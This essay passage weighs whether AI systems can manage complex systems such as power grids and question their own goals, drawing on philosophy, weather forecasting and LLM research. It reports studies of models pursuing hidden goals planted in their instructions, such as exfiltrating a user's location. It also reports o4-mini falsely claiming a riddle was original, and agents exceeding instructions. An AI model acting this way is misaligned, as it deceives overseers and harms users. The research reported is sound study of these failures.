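The first premise is that a computer needs an adequate model. Nobody had to write down equations for conversation before building a chatbot, because training sets the weights. Landgrebe and Smith count the trained system as a mathematical model too, an "implicit" one, and think that implicit models will also fail. If implicit models count, the premise is true of any program, but their claim that no adequate model is possible becomes a prediction about what training can achieve.

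They made such a prediction in the 2022 book. Rapaport quotes them as saying it is impossible "to even begin to collect" the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation. ChatGPT appeared later that year. Rapaport thinks it arguably does give appropriate responses, though he agrees with them that it does not understand what it writes. For judging whether a machine can run a power grid, the quality of its responses matters more than whether it understands them.

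Rapaport's other main objection is that partial models may be enough. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. But human drivers don't have it, and he suggests judging the cars by whether they reduce the total number of serious accidents. He adds that every model leaves things out, and that a mind which left nothing out would be too overwhelmed by detail to act. People act on incomplete pictures of the world, so he sees no reason a machine could not.

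Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demanded perfection. They say nobody can model, at any level of exactness, how even a foraging parrot masters a situation new to it. This is a fair correction about brains, but a manager needs a machine that handles the grid well, not one that reproduces how a parrot works.

### Does the brain escape the limit?

A limit on mathematical models gives people an advantage only if it doesn't also apply to people. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith support their claim about the brain by citing their book and by defining intelligence as the ability to respond adequately without preparation. A definition can't show that people have this ability or how often they use it successfully, and the paper describes no experiment comparing people and machines on the same unfamiliar system.

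The phrase "without any preparation" is also doubtful. They have argued elsewhere that humans evolved to cope with constantly changing surroundings, but evolution is itself a very long preparation, in which most variants that coped badly left no descendants. A grid operator has years of training as well. If she handles a fault that she has never seen before, she has still had general preparation for it. Developers hope to give machines general preparation too, and one has to measure how far they succeed.

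Simon raises a dilemma for the view that people can cope with complex systems but machines can't. He doubts that individuals really cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes. To the extent that they do cope with hurricanes, their best tools are arguably computer models, which are imperfect. If using these models counts as coping, then imperfect models are good enough and a machine can cope too. If coping requires something better, people don't cope either.

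Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people cope in daily life without calculating anything. A child, for example, finds her way through a crowded playground without solving equations. But if one can respond well to a complex system without a mathematical model of it, then a machine may not need such a model either. The machine's program is a mathematical object, but it doesn't have to be a model of the playground. A thermostat keeps a house warm through a storm by comparing the indoor temperature with a setting, without a model of the weather.

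Another argument is that the brain is itself too complex to copy. Simon answers that copying a particular brain is different from building something of the same general kind. Meteorologists may be unable to model a particular hurricane well enough to predict to the minute when it will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, an AI would need human-level intelligence, but it wouldn't need to be a replica of anyone. He adds that some computer processes have many of the features that supposedly make brains impossible to model. For instance, training a neural network can be non-ergodic, because the process may settle in one region of possible weights and never visit the others.

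### Weather forecasting

The weather is a good test case because it meets Landgrebe and Smith's definition of a complex system and because forecasters check their predictions every day. Landgrebe and Smith call a weather forecast a "partial emulation" of the actual weather, so they accept that partial models exist. Forecasting tests whether such models are good enough to use and whether machines can learn them from data.

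The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long made its forecasts by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere. In 2025 it began to run a second system, AIFS, alongside the first. AIFS uses neural networks that have learned from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. One version produces a single forecast, and another produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows how uncertain the outcome is.

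Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS beats the physics-based system on most measures, typically with errors 5–15% lower in the medium range. It forecasts rain and snow equally well half a day to a day further ahead, so its five-day forecast is about as good as the older system's forecast for four to four and a half days. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better, but it tends to underestimate their strength. The centre's advisory committee noted that AIFS had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months, as had other learned models.

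AIFS has not made the physics-based system redundant. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* gives the resolution of AIFS as 31 km, against 9 km for the physics-based system, which the centre still considers indispensable for fine detail. When ECMWF compared forecasts with weather-station readings, it found the physics-based ensemble better at forecasting wind speed near the ground. The latest AIFS ensemble still takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system, according to ECMWF's technical notes.

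That dependence caused a small case of distribution shift in May 2026, when the centre upgraded the physics-based system and so changed the data that AIFS starts from. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that AIFS forecasts in the new set-up scored worse than before in some respects, most of all in the Arctic. But when the old and new versions of AIFS both started from the upgraded data, the new version did better, because its training had included some of those data. The shift made some forecasts worse, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect, and people had to notice the problem and retrain AIFS to reduce it.

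Record-breaking weather is a harder test. *Beyond the record* (2026) explains that the equations in a physics-based model don't change when weather passes a historical record, while a learned model has only a few decades of past weather to learn from. In the first global assessment of AI forecasts of record-breaking extremes, also published in 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much. They concluded that such models are structurally limited in extrapolating beyond their training data.

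Three papers from October 2026 reopen the question. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) tested AI ensembles on extreme heat over land worldwide and found that they did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, even for records. The paper does not rule out that AI models have trouble beyond their training data, but it finds that any such trouble does not currently make their forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ensemble's. *Beyond the record* also disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

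*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines why the studies disagree. It compares three AI models with the centre's physics-based model, using the same 708 starting times in 2022 and the same list of records, and traces differences in the rankings to how researchers evaluate the forecasts. If researchers looked only at days on which a record fell, for example, a model that predicted record heat every day would never miss one, so they also have to count false alarms.

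These results do not show that learned models can cope with anything new. The October papers define records by place, and the comparison of evaluation methods also defines them by month. A temperature that breaks the April record in one town may be ordinary there in June, or in April a few hundred kilometres further south, so the training data may include many examples of similar weather. Physical laws also stay the same, and a forecast doesn't change the weather, whereas traders may change their plans because of a forecast. Still, the weather results refute the claim that machines can't learn useful models of complex systems.

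### Two results that apply to any controller

Control theory has general results about what any controller needs, whether it is a person or a machine. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set out one of them, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

Suppose 12 different faults can hit a grid and the controller has three possible responses. Ashby assumes that, for any one response, the 12 faults lead to 12 different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one fault, so the three responses together can produce it for at most three faults. Even a perfect controller must therefore leave at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, it would need 12 responses.

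This assumption often fails because one response can deal with many disturbances. A large battery, for example, can cover any small shortfall in supply, whatever caused it. The minimum number of outcomes set by the law is then smaller, or too small to matter. The law also counts outcomes regardless of whether they are bad, so four slightly different voltages count as more outcomes than one blackout, even though all four may be fine.

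Ashby's law can support either side of the debate about human control. A machine with a fixed list of three responses may do worse than an operator who thinks of a fourth, but only until an engineer adds it to the list. Ashby also showed that a controller's power to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to take in and pass on information. This limit can favour a machine that reads thousands of sensors every second over a person watching a few screens.

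In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published another result in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. This seems to support Landgrebe and Smith. If a good controller must be a model of the system it controls, and machines cannot adequately model complex systems, then machines apparently can't control them well.

The theorem is much weaker than its title. Conant and Ashby consider a system with various states, a regulator that chooses an action in each, and an outcome that depends on the state and the action. They call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that the outcome has the lowest possible entropy. If a regulator gets different outcomes from the same state, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the one that is already more common overall. So a good regulator gets a single outcome from each state, and the simplest good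 regulator always takes the same action in the same state.

The "model" in the title is this rule from states to actions. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it would qualify, as would a regulator that always does the same thing, if that is best. The theorem doesn't require the regulator to represent how the system works or to predict anything. It also doesn't cover how a regulator could learn the rule or what it should do when it can't observe the whole state. Success is measured only by how predictable the outcome is, so a controller that blacked out the grid every night would count as perfectly successful.

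Even if we read "model" in the demanding sense that Landgrebe and Smith need, the theorem would not favour people, because it applies to human regulators too. If every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, and complex systems have no adequate model, then humans cannot be good regulators of complex systems either.

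## Can people question their own programming?

Conant and Ashby's theorem does not address whether an outcome is worth having. People do ask this, and those who want humans to stay in charge often base their argument on it. They say that people can question their own programming, meaning the rules, habits, assumptions and goals that they never chose and normally act on without examining, while a machine can only carry out its programming.

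### Four meanings of the claim

Imagine an operator in the control room of a regional grid. Her training taught her to keep down the number of minutes that the average customer spends without power each year. When supply runs short she has to cut somebody off, and she can protect the average by choosing districts with few customers. After ten years she starts to have doubts. That could mean any of four things:

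- She changes her method. She finds that switching the lines back on in a different order reconnects people sooner. The target stays as it was.
- She finds an error in a belief or rule. Her manual gives 20 minutes as the time a rural line takes to recover, but the logs show that it takes an hour, so the rule has been adding to the average it should reduce.
- She revises a goal. The manual is now correct and she is meeting the target, but she decides that the target is wrong. It counts an hour without power in an empty holiday home the same as an hour in a house where somebody depends on a breathing machine.
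- She inspects or alters the mechanism that produces her thoughts. She wonders why she took ten years to see this, suspects that her yearly bonus made her reluctant to look, and tries to train herself out of the habit.

Software can change its methods, as a program does when it searches for a better schedule. It can also find some errors in its assumptions, such as a demand forecast that leaves out solar panels. But a scheduler built to minimise one number can't revise that goal. If people have a principled advantage, it is probably that they can revise their goals. They might also have one in inspecting their own mechanism, though machines may turn out to have better access to theirs.

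### Rebelling against the genes

The biologist Richard Dawkins made a famous version of the claim at the end of *The Selfish Gene* (1976): "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." By "replicators" he meant genes and memes, his term for ideas and customs. Natural selection favours genes whose effects get them copied, so animals, including people, have evolved to tend to spread their genes. Dawkins thought that memes spread in a similar way, and argued that people can resist both genes and memes because they can foresee consequences.

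Steven Rose, Leon Kamin and Richard Lewontin accused Richard Dawkins of bringing in a free will outside biology. Dawkins answered that genes influence behaviour only statistically and that other influences can override them. He argued that our brains are independent enough of our genes to act against them, as we do whenever we use contraception.

Contraception is a weak example of questioning one's goals. Hardly anybody has ever had the goal of copying their genes. Evolution gave people a desire for sex, which used to have that effect, and couples who use contraception satisfy that desire rather than question it. The example does show that a blind process which favours one result can build something that pursues another. The same could happen to a machine if training that rewards one result leaves it with different goals.

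In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich describes people as robots that genes built to get themselves copied, and asks what about the human mind makes a rebellion possible. Susan Blackmore, reviewing the book, adds that the genes have these robots "on a very long leash". Stanovich explains how the robots can use this freedom in Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview that looks back on the book. Many mental processes run automatically when triggered. Others depend on what he calls decoupling, in which the mind copies one of its own representations and keeps the copy apart from its picture of the real world. It can then change the copy without confusing it with reality. The operator can imagine running the grid to a different target for a winter, and ask whether she prefers the result, while still meeting the old target. Stanovich thinks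 people criticise their own goals in this way, and that it takes a lot of mental effort.

Computers can easily do decoupling. For example, planning software can copy a model of the grid, give the copy a new target and simulate a whole winter. But both the software and a human operator need a standard for judging whether the winter went better under the new target than under the old one.

### Standing back from a desire

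The philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked for such a standard in second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the idea with two drug addicts who both crave the drug. One wishes he didn't, and the other doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt calls the indifferent addict a wanton. He thinks animals and children are wantons too, and that only a being with preferences about its own desires is a person. One objection in the notes is that this is a bit stipulative, since an adult without such preferences would surely still be a person.

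Later, Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, traced the ability to a division that people introduce into their own minds. They can have a feeling and observe it at the same time, and then approve of it or wish it gone. He thinks humans are "unique (probably)" in this. An insect keeps adjusting its escape when somebody tries to swat it. Frankfurt calls this behavior intelligent, but the insect can't ask whether escaping is a goal it wants to have.

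Frankfurt also holds that a person makes an attitude her own by accepting it, wherever it came from. Aristotle, by contrast, held people responsible for their characters because they had helped to cause them. The operator's employer gave her the reliability target, but it became hers when she identified with it. It stops being hers if she renounces it and struggles against it, even if she still winces when the number goes up.

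If Frankfurt is right, a machine's goals could be its own even if somebody else chose them. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) made a similar point to a reader of his blog in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*. He wrote that human goals come from genes, upbringing and education, and that he has adopted his as his own and is perfectly happy with them. He expects that advanced AI systems would most likely be just as content. But one can be content with a goal without having examined it.

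In *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures from 1992, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard describes how people examine their own desires. A person feels a strong impulse to act on a desire. She then steps back to look at the impulse and has to decide whether the desire is really a reason to act. As long as she keeps reflecting, she can't go ahead without a reason. Korsgaard thinks other animals don't have this problem, because their attention stays fixed on the world.

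This account doesn't depend on human biology. Korsgaard argues that alien scientists would share our most general ideas of right and good, because to be scientists they must have asked themselves what they ought to believe. The same would be true of a machine whose mind had this reflective structure. She also says that reflection doesn't have irresistible power over people, and that they know their own minds no more certainly than they know anything else.

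In 2019, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a distinction that applies more directly to the control room. He used "reckoning" for what computers do, which is to calculate with symbols or patterns whose meaning matters to people but not to the computer. He used "judgement" for deliberation by someone who is committed to getting things right and takes responsibility for what follows. A system that minimises customer minutes is reckoning, while the operator uses judgement when she remembers that the minutes stand for people's lives and sees that the number no longer measures what the company cares about.

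Smith argued that neither the machine learning of 2019 nor the approaches researchers then planned would produce judgement. His argument leaves open whether other kinds of machine could. He also presented judgement as an ideal we should hold human intelligence to, so he didn't assume that people usually live up to it.

### Deutsch on thinkers and obedient programs

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch presents a theory of thinking in which people need no special faculty to question their goals. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing and then looking for errors in their guesses, rather than by deriving it from evidence. In one of Deutsch's examples, someone in prehistory who is learning to make fire sees an elder cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling, but has to guess what each action is for. Most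 guesses are wrong at first, so the learner also needs ways to correct them. Deutsch argues that statistical updating can't do all of this, because it can adjust or choose among existing guesses but can't create new ones.

On this theory, goals are ideas like any others, and people invent, criticise and change them in the same search as their beliefs. If the operator suspects that the reliability target is wrong, she thinks of objections to her guess and sees whether it survives them, just as she would if she suspected a fault in a transformer.

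A program confined to a fixed goal can't question that goal. Deutsch uses the example of chess programs, and says that every improvement in them since Turing designed one in 1948 has come from confining the program more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A thinking player could decide not to win, go for the most interesting position, or invent a new game. The program plays well because its designers have excluded such ideas. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the summary of a talk, Deutsch and Siskin call AI "the opposite of AGI".

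Deutsch's theory does not favour brains over machines. He holds that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. An artificial mind could therefore guess and criticise as people do, and he would call it a person. Humans can also become obedient programs. Deutsch argues that human societies hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years because they trained children to dread anything new. By adulthood, he writes, these children "had in effect been reduced to AIs". His theory therefore separates thinkers from obedient programs, and both groups could include humans and machines.

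Deutsch also expects that developers who want a thinking machine will have to stop training programs to meet a testable objective, partly because he doubts that anyone can test for disobedience. But a system that developers train by a fixed criterion needn't end up with a fixed goal. Natural selection produced people, and its criterion was also fixed, the number of copies a gene leaves. An LLM-based agent also isn't much like a chess program, because it can write objections to its goal.

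Universality also rules out a principled advantage for machines. Deutsch concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, limited only by speed and memory, which he expects technology to equalise. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he wrote that humans and AIs would always be equal "in every important sense".

Häggström objects that people have plenty of shortcomings here and now, whatever they might achieve in theory. If universality meant that an army of robots couldn't wipe out humanity, he says, it would also mean that he couldn't lose a game of chess to Magnus Carlsen. The reader he was debating denied that Deutsch had ever argued this about robots, and Deutsch does make an exception for speed and memory. That exception matters a great deal to anyone running a complex system. Perhaps Häggström could eventually understand every idea Carlsen has about chess, but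 Carlsen has them during the game. A fault can spread through a power grid in seconds, so a response that takes the operator a month to work out comes too late.

Deutsch's reasoning also has a gap, because brains could emulate a computation without being able to grasp the thought it produces. With enough paper and patience, a person could emulate any program by carrying out its steps by hand, without understanding what it was doing.

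### How well do people know their own reasons?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know why they do things. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everybody denied that it could have mattered.

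Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that position may not have been the real reason for the shoppers' choices. Suppose the shoppers looked from left to right and kept the latest pair whenever it seemed at least as good as the one before. They would tend to choose a pair on the right, and they'd be correct to say they had compared quality.

That explanation doesn't fit another study in Nisbett and Wilson's paper, in which 128 students read a file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied details such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee in the interview, and measured how much each detail changed the students' ratings of her. The students also estimated how much each detail had influenced them. Their estimates were accurate for their ratings of her intelligence, but bore almost no relation to the real effects for the other ratings,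 including how much they liked her. Other people, who only guessed how such details would influence somebody, gave much the same answers. The operator's explanation of why she trusted her target for ten years may likewise be no better than one a colleague could make up.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested in 2005 whether people notice when they get something they didn't choose. They showed 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the volunteer to explain the choice. The volunteers noticed immediately in only 13% of these trials. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included cases in which a volunteer later claimed to have suspected something. One man explained that he liked earrings, although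 the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

Few people care much about a choice between two photographs of strangers, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the same thing with moral opinions in 2012. They asked 160 people to mark how far they agreed with moral statements. A hidden mechanism on the clipboard then replaced two of the statements with their opposites, and the participants read out their answers and explained them. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued well for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. They had no reason to expect a trick, and some may have had no firm opinion to begin with. Still, people who don't notice that a principle they stated has been reversed are badly placed to criticise it.

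People are better at seeing bias in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, who named it in 2002, asked Stanford students to compare themselves with other students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness. Most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then described this common tendency and asked those students how accurate their ratings had been. Only 24% thought they had rated themselves too highly, while 63% thought their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest.

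Higher cognitive ability doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described several well-known biases to 482 students and asked how prone to each they and their fellow students were. The students mostly thought that others were more prone, and the gap was, if anything, slightly larger among students with higher test scores. Those high scorers might have been right about themselves, since Stanovich reports in the interview with Beautiful Minds that cognitive ability has correlations of 0.25 to 0.35 with avoiding errors such as overconfidence (1 would be a perfect correlation). But in the 2012 research, people who didn't rate others as more prone were no better than the rest at avoiding the biases.

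Pronin's explanation is that people look inward for signs of bias in themselves but judge others by their behavior. Because people usually can't feel a bias working, they find none in themselves and conclude that they are fair. If so, the operator should pay more attention to what her colleagues say about her decisions than to her own sense that she was objective.

All these experiments were short, but people revise their goals over longer periods. Deutsch points out that our ancestors thought it honourable to beat children bloody for disobedience, and before that to own slaves, and that we are now ashamed of both. These changes took generations of argument, in which people mostly criticised one another.

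### The regress

The operator rejects her target because it is unfair to people who need electricity to stay alive. But she didn't choose her sense of fairness either. She got it from her parents, her school and probably her genes. Any standard she used to criticise it would also be part of her programming, and she could question that standard too.

Frankfurt's theory of second-order desires has the same problem. If the operator wants to stop caring about the target, she could be a wanton about that second-order desire too, unless she has a third-order desire to back it up, and so on without end. Frankfurt at first replied that a person can stop the series by committing herself decisively. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this is arbitrary and just forbids further questions (Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). Frankfurt later conceded that his account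 of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

Korsgaard answers the regress by appealing to identity. People value themselves under descriptions such as engineer, mother or citizen, and these descriptions determine what they count as a reason. If the operator asks why any such identity should matter, Korsgaard replies that a reflective being can't act at all without one. The operator must therefore value being the kind of creature that needs an identity, which Korsgaard equates with valuing one's own humanity. This may explain why reflection has to end somewhere, but it doesn't settle which target the operator should choose. As an engineer she may care most about the average, but as a neighbour she may care most about the breathing machine. Korsgaard leaves open how to resolve such conflicts.

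Stanovich calls his approach to evaluating memes "Neurathian", after the philosopher Otto Neurath. Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. The sailors can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it.

The operator can criticise her own programming when two parts of it conflict. If her target conflicts with her sense of fairness, she can use either against the other, and next year she might use something else to criticise her idea of fairness. The regress does show that she can't step outside all of her programming to judge it, but she doesn't need to.

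Working piece by piece has drawbacks. When two parts conflict, she may throw out the better one and decide that fairness is sentimental. If all the parts share a fault, they won't conflict over it, and she may never find it. For example, her training may have taught her both the target and what counts as evidence against it, so she dismisses complaints from villages as noise.

An operator can check her beliefs against evidence. For example, the logs will show that a rural line takes an hour to recover, even if the manual gives a different time. But no instrument measures whether her goal is right, so to find out what is wrong with it, she has to rely mainly on her other values and the objections of people with different ones.

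### Is a machine's position any different?

A program faces the same regress. An LLM-based agent uses weights that its developers trained to criticise its instructions, and it uses the same weights if it then examines its standards. People also have to use their programming to criticise it, so the regress can't be what makes machines worse at questioning their own programming.

The philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, thinks the difference is in how a system relates to its own claims. He argues that a machine with the human kind of self-consciousness would have to treat its assertions as lasting commitments and keep track of them. It would have to notice when they conflicted with one another or with new evidence, try to resolve the conflict truthfully, and give up a commitment because it had learned that the commitment was false. In his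 view, current language models fail to do this. They often abandon a correct answer as soon as a user challenges it, and a correction made in one conversation normally doesn't carry over to the next.

Rousse argues for these claims about language models but doesn't test them. He presents his requirements as targets for engineers, so he isn't claiming that machines could never meet them. Some agents already use stored notes to keep a record from one task to the next. His demand for a drive toward truth would be harder to meet. He thinks a model that writes "You are right, I was mistaken" has only produced a suitable reply. This matters in the control room if the model also gives way when it was right. People sometimes fail here too, like the volunteers who defended the opposite of their own moral opinions.

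Machines may have an advantage over people because their mechanisms are easier to inspect and alter. The operator can't examine her own neurons or make a copy of herself that doesn't care about bonuses to see whether it chooses a better target. Engineers can copy a program, change the copy and compare the two on the same thousand winters. They could also let the program run the comparison itself. They can read all its weights, although they often can't tell from billions of numbers why it gave a particular answer.

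Rousse points out that when we hold somebody to account, we assume that the same person persists over time and owns what she said before. But developers can retrain a system, restore an earlier version or run many copies at once, and it may then be unclear which version or copy has to answer for last month's blackout.

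## Can today's AI systems find their own errors and question their own assumptions?

The regress favours neither people nor machines, so one has to measure how well each criticises its own programming. An operator can change her method, find an error in a rule, revise a goal or examine the mechanism behind her thoughts. Researchers have tested LLMs on versions of all four. Most of the tested models are more than a year old, and developers have since released stronger ones.

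### Changing the method

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows the patient's history better than she does. She could trust her own judgement, trust his, or use a risk score. Choosing among these strategies takes metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. She has to find the information each strategy needs, decide what to do when strategies conflict, and check that the result makes sense.

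LLMs can do simple versions of this. They can sort maths problems by the procedure that would solve them and, on easier problems, judge whether a step went in the right direction. A user can also prompt a model to break a problem into parts, try several lines of reasoning, or consider whether it might be wrong, but then the user has decided that the model should think again. An engineer could automate this by programming the agent to prompt the model every ten minutes to consider whether it might be wrong, and Johnson and colleagues suggest building in checkpoints of this kind. Whether that helps depends on how well the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

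### Finding errors in their own answers

In 2023, models were bad at finding their own errors. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again using the review. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89% after two rounds of review. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The request for a review may have pushed it towards a different option.

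If GPT-4 had corrected all nine of its wrong answers but also changed one in ten of its 191 right answers, its score would still have fallen. A checker's false alarm rate, the share of sound cases that it reports as faulty, therefore matters more the better the original work is. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop GPT-4 from changing right answers, its score rose to 97.5%.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) points to the same weakness. Models couldn't find a mistake in their reasoning, but they could correct it once somebody told them where it was.

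Having copies of a model check one another improved its answers to maths problems, but less than voting did. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate each problem for two rounds, which took nine responses in all. This raised accuracy from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%. Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but it can't remove an error that most of the copies make.

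Developers have since trained reasoning models, which often recheck a step as they write out their working. A program can mark a maths answer or test a piece of code, so developers can reward the model for corrections that work. Many tasks in managing a complex system can't be checked this way, at least not until it is too late to fix the error.

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave models a task with clear rules but no single correct answer. The models had to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of trick questions. In one existing item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker must find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Each new item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not be copied from the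 published tests.

The eight models were GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's reasoning model. Each model produced four items per session over eight sessions. In half the sessions it had to invent the items, and in the other half it had to find existing trick questions from outside the test. Three LLMs judged every item, and an item failed if any of them rejected it. The model then had to explain what was wrong with its failed items, write advice for itself, and try again with that advice. The judges therefore detected the errors, and the model only had to diagnose and repair them.

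The models got 23% of the items right at the first attempt and 44% after the second. A second attempt would produce most of this gain without any reflection. If each failed item got another try with the same 23% chance of success, the total would rise to about 41% (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23). The same calculation gives 31% for invented items, but the models reached only 28%. It gives 49% for items they had to find, and they reached 60%, so reflection may have helped there. Weatherhead and colleagues also had the models try again without any advice, and this worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice.

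When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85% of the time. Chance alone would give about 75%, because a few kinds of failure were so common. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that keep doubling. In its written reasoning, it mentioned the rule against copying and falsely claimed that the riddle wasn't in the test. On its second attempt, it chose the same riddle with the same justification. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the original items when asked, so o4-mini probably had the knowledge it needed and didn't use it to check its own work.

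Five of the eight were reasoning models, and they had no advantage. According to the study's averages for each model, they gained about 22 percentage points from the second attempt, as did the other three. (One of the study's statistical analyses gives the reasoning models a smaller gain.)

Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that these models lack the active monitoring that helps people keep to a rule. However, they didn't give people the same task, so the study doesn't show whether people would do better. The LLM judges agreed only moderately with human raters (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but two human raters agreed with each other about as much (0.55). The code is public, so anyone can repeat the test on newer models.

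### Stating a goal and judging it

An operator can criticise her goal only if she knows what it is and is willing to state it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested in *Spilling the Beans* whether training could make a model admit to a goal it had been told to hide. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school question and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. Half the answers were deliberately wrong, so that the model had errors to admit.

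They then gave it much longer tasks and put a secret goal in its instructions. For example, while booking travel for a group of visitors, it had to use only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. While planning a day trip, it had to send the user's location to an outside email address.

When Li and colleagues asked the original GPT-4.1 afterwards whether it had a secret goal, it always denied having one. The retrained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely confessed in no more than 1% of the cases in which it had no secret goal. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and mostly did so even when its instructions supplied an innocent cover story.

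This is a good result for honesty, but it shows little about self-criticism, because the secret goal was written in the model's instructions and the model only had to repeat it. The retrained model also pursued its secret goals about as often as before. It could state its goal more reliably than it could recognise what was wrong with it. Questions about whether its conduct was harmful worked less well than questions about whether it was hiding something, partly because some of the goals, such as overpaying for flights, were undesirable without being obviously harmful.

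Questioning an assumption also requires admitting that one doesn't know something. Johnson and colleagues report that generative models often make up an answer instead, and that they struggle to understand their own goals and abilities and the strength of their evidence. This would be dangerous in a control room. If a model has no data on how long a rural line takes to recover and makes up a figure of 20 minutes, the operator may assume it came from the manual.

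Training may be part of the cause. Weatherhead and colleagues describe research by OpenAI suggesting that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can encourage it to give plausible answers instead of "I don't know". Rewarding "I don't know" might have stopped o4-mini from copying the lily-pad riddle, but it would not have made the model check the riddle against the items available to it.

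Johnson and colleagues think metacognition is the weakest part of current AI when a problem has no calculable answer because values conflict, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the process keeps changing. Managers of complex systems face all of these difficulties. Setting a goal for an AI system is also such a problem, since people disagree about values and revise them over time. Johnson and colleagues would train a machine in good reasoning rather than fix today's values in it, and let people and machines keep adjusting their rules and principles to one another. The machine's job would then include criticising goals.

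Their opinion article doesn't demonstrate a machine that can do this, and they are unsure whether more training would be enough. Training usually rewards a model's output regardless of the reasoning that produced it, so a model can learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without reasoning wisely. If the design of current models is the obstacle, engineers would have to change it, for instance by adding a separate part that audits the reasoning. In either case, better engineering might close the gap, so the human advantage would be empirical rather than principled.

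AI agents exceeded their instructions several times in 2026, but an agent can depart from an instruction without having a sound objection to it.

### Noticing their own internal states

An LLM doesn't normally read its own weights, but it might have some access to its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic by altering the activations of Claude models and asking the models whether they noticed.

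He represented the idea of bread as a list of numbers, which he got by recording a model's activations when he asked it about bread and subtracting the average of its activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. To inject the idea, he added the numbers to the activations of one layer from just before the question until the end of the reply. To succeed, the model had to name the concept and report an injected thought before it had written the word. Otherwise, it could have inferred the answer from its own output.

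Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing planted. The injections didn't increase its yes answers to unrelated questions, so they hadn't simply made it more inclined to say yes. Some failures were odd, as when Lindsey planted the ocean and a model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

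In another experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own earlier reply. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. But when he also planted the idea of bread in the activations from just before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It apparently used its earlier internal state, and not only the text, to judge whether the word was its own.

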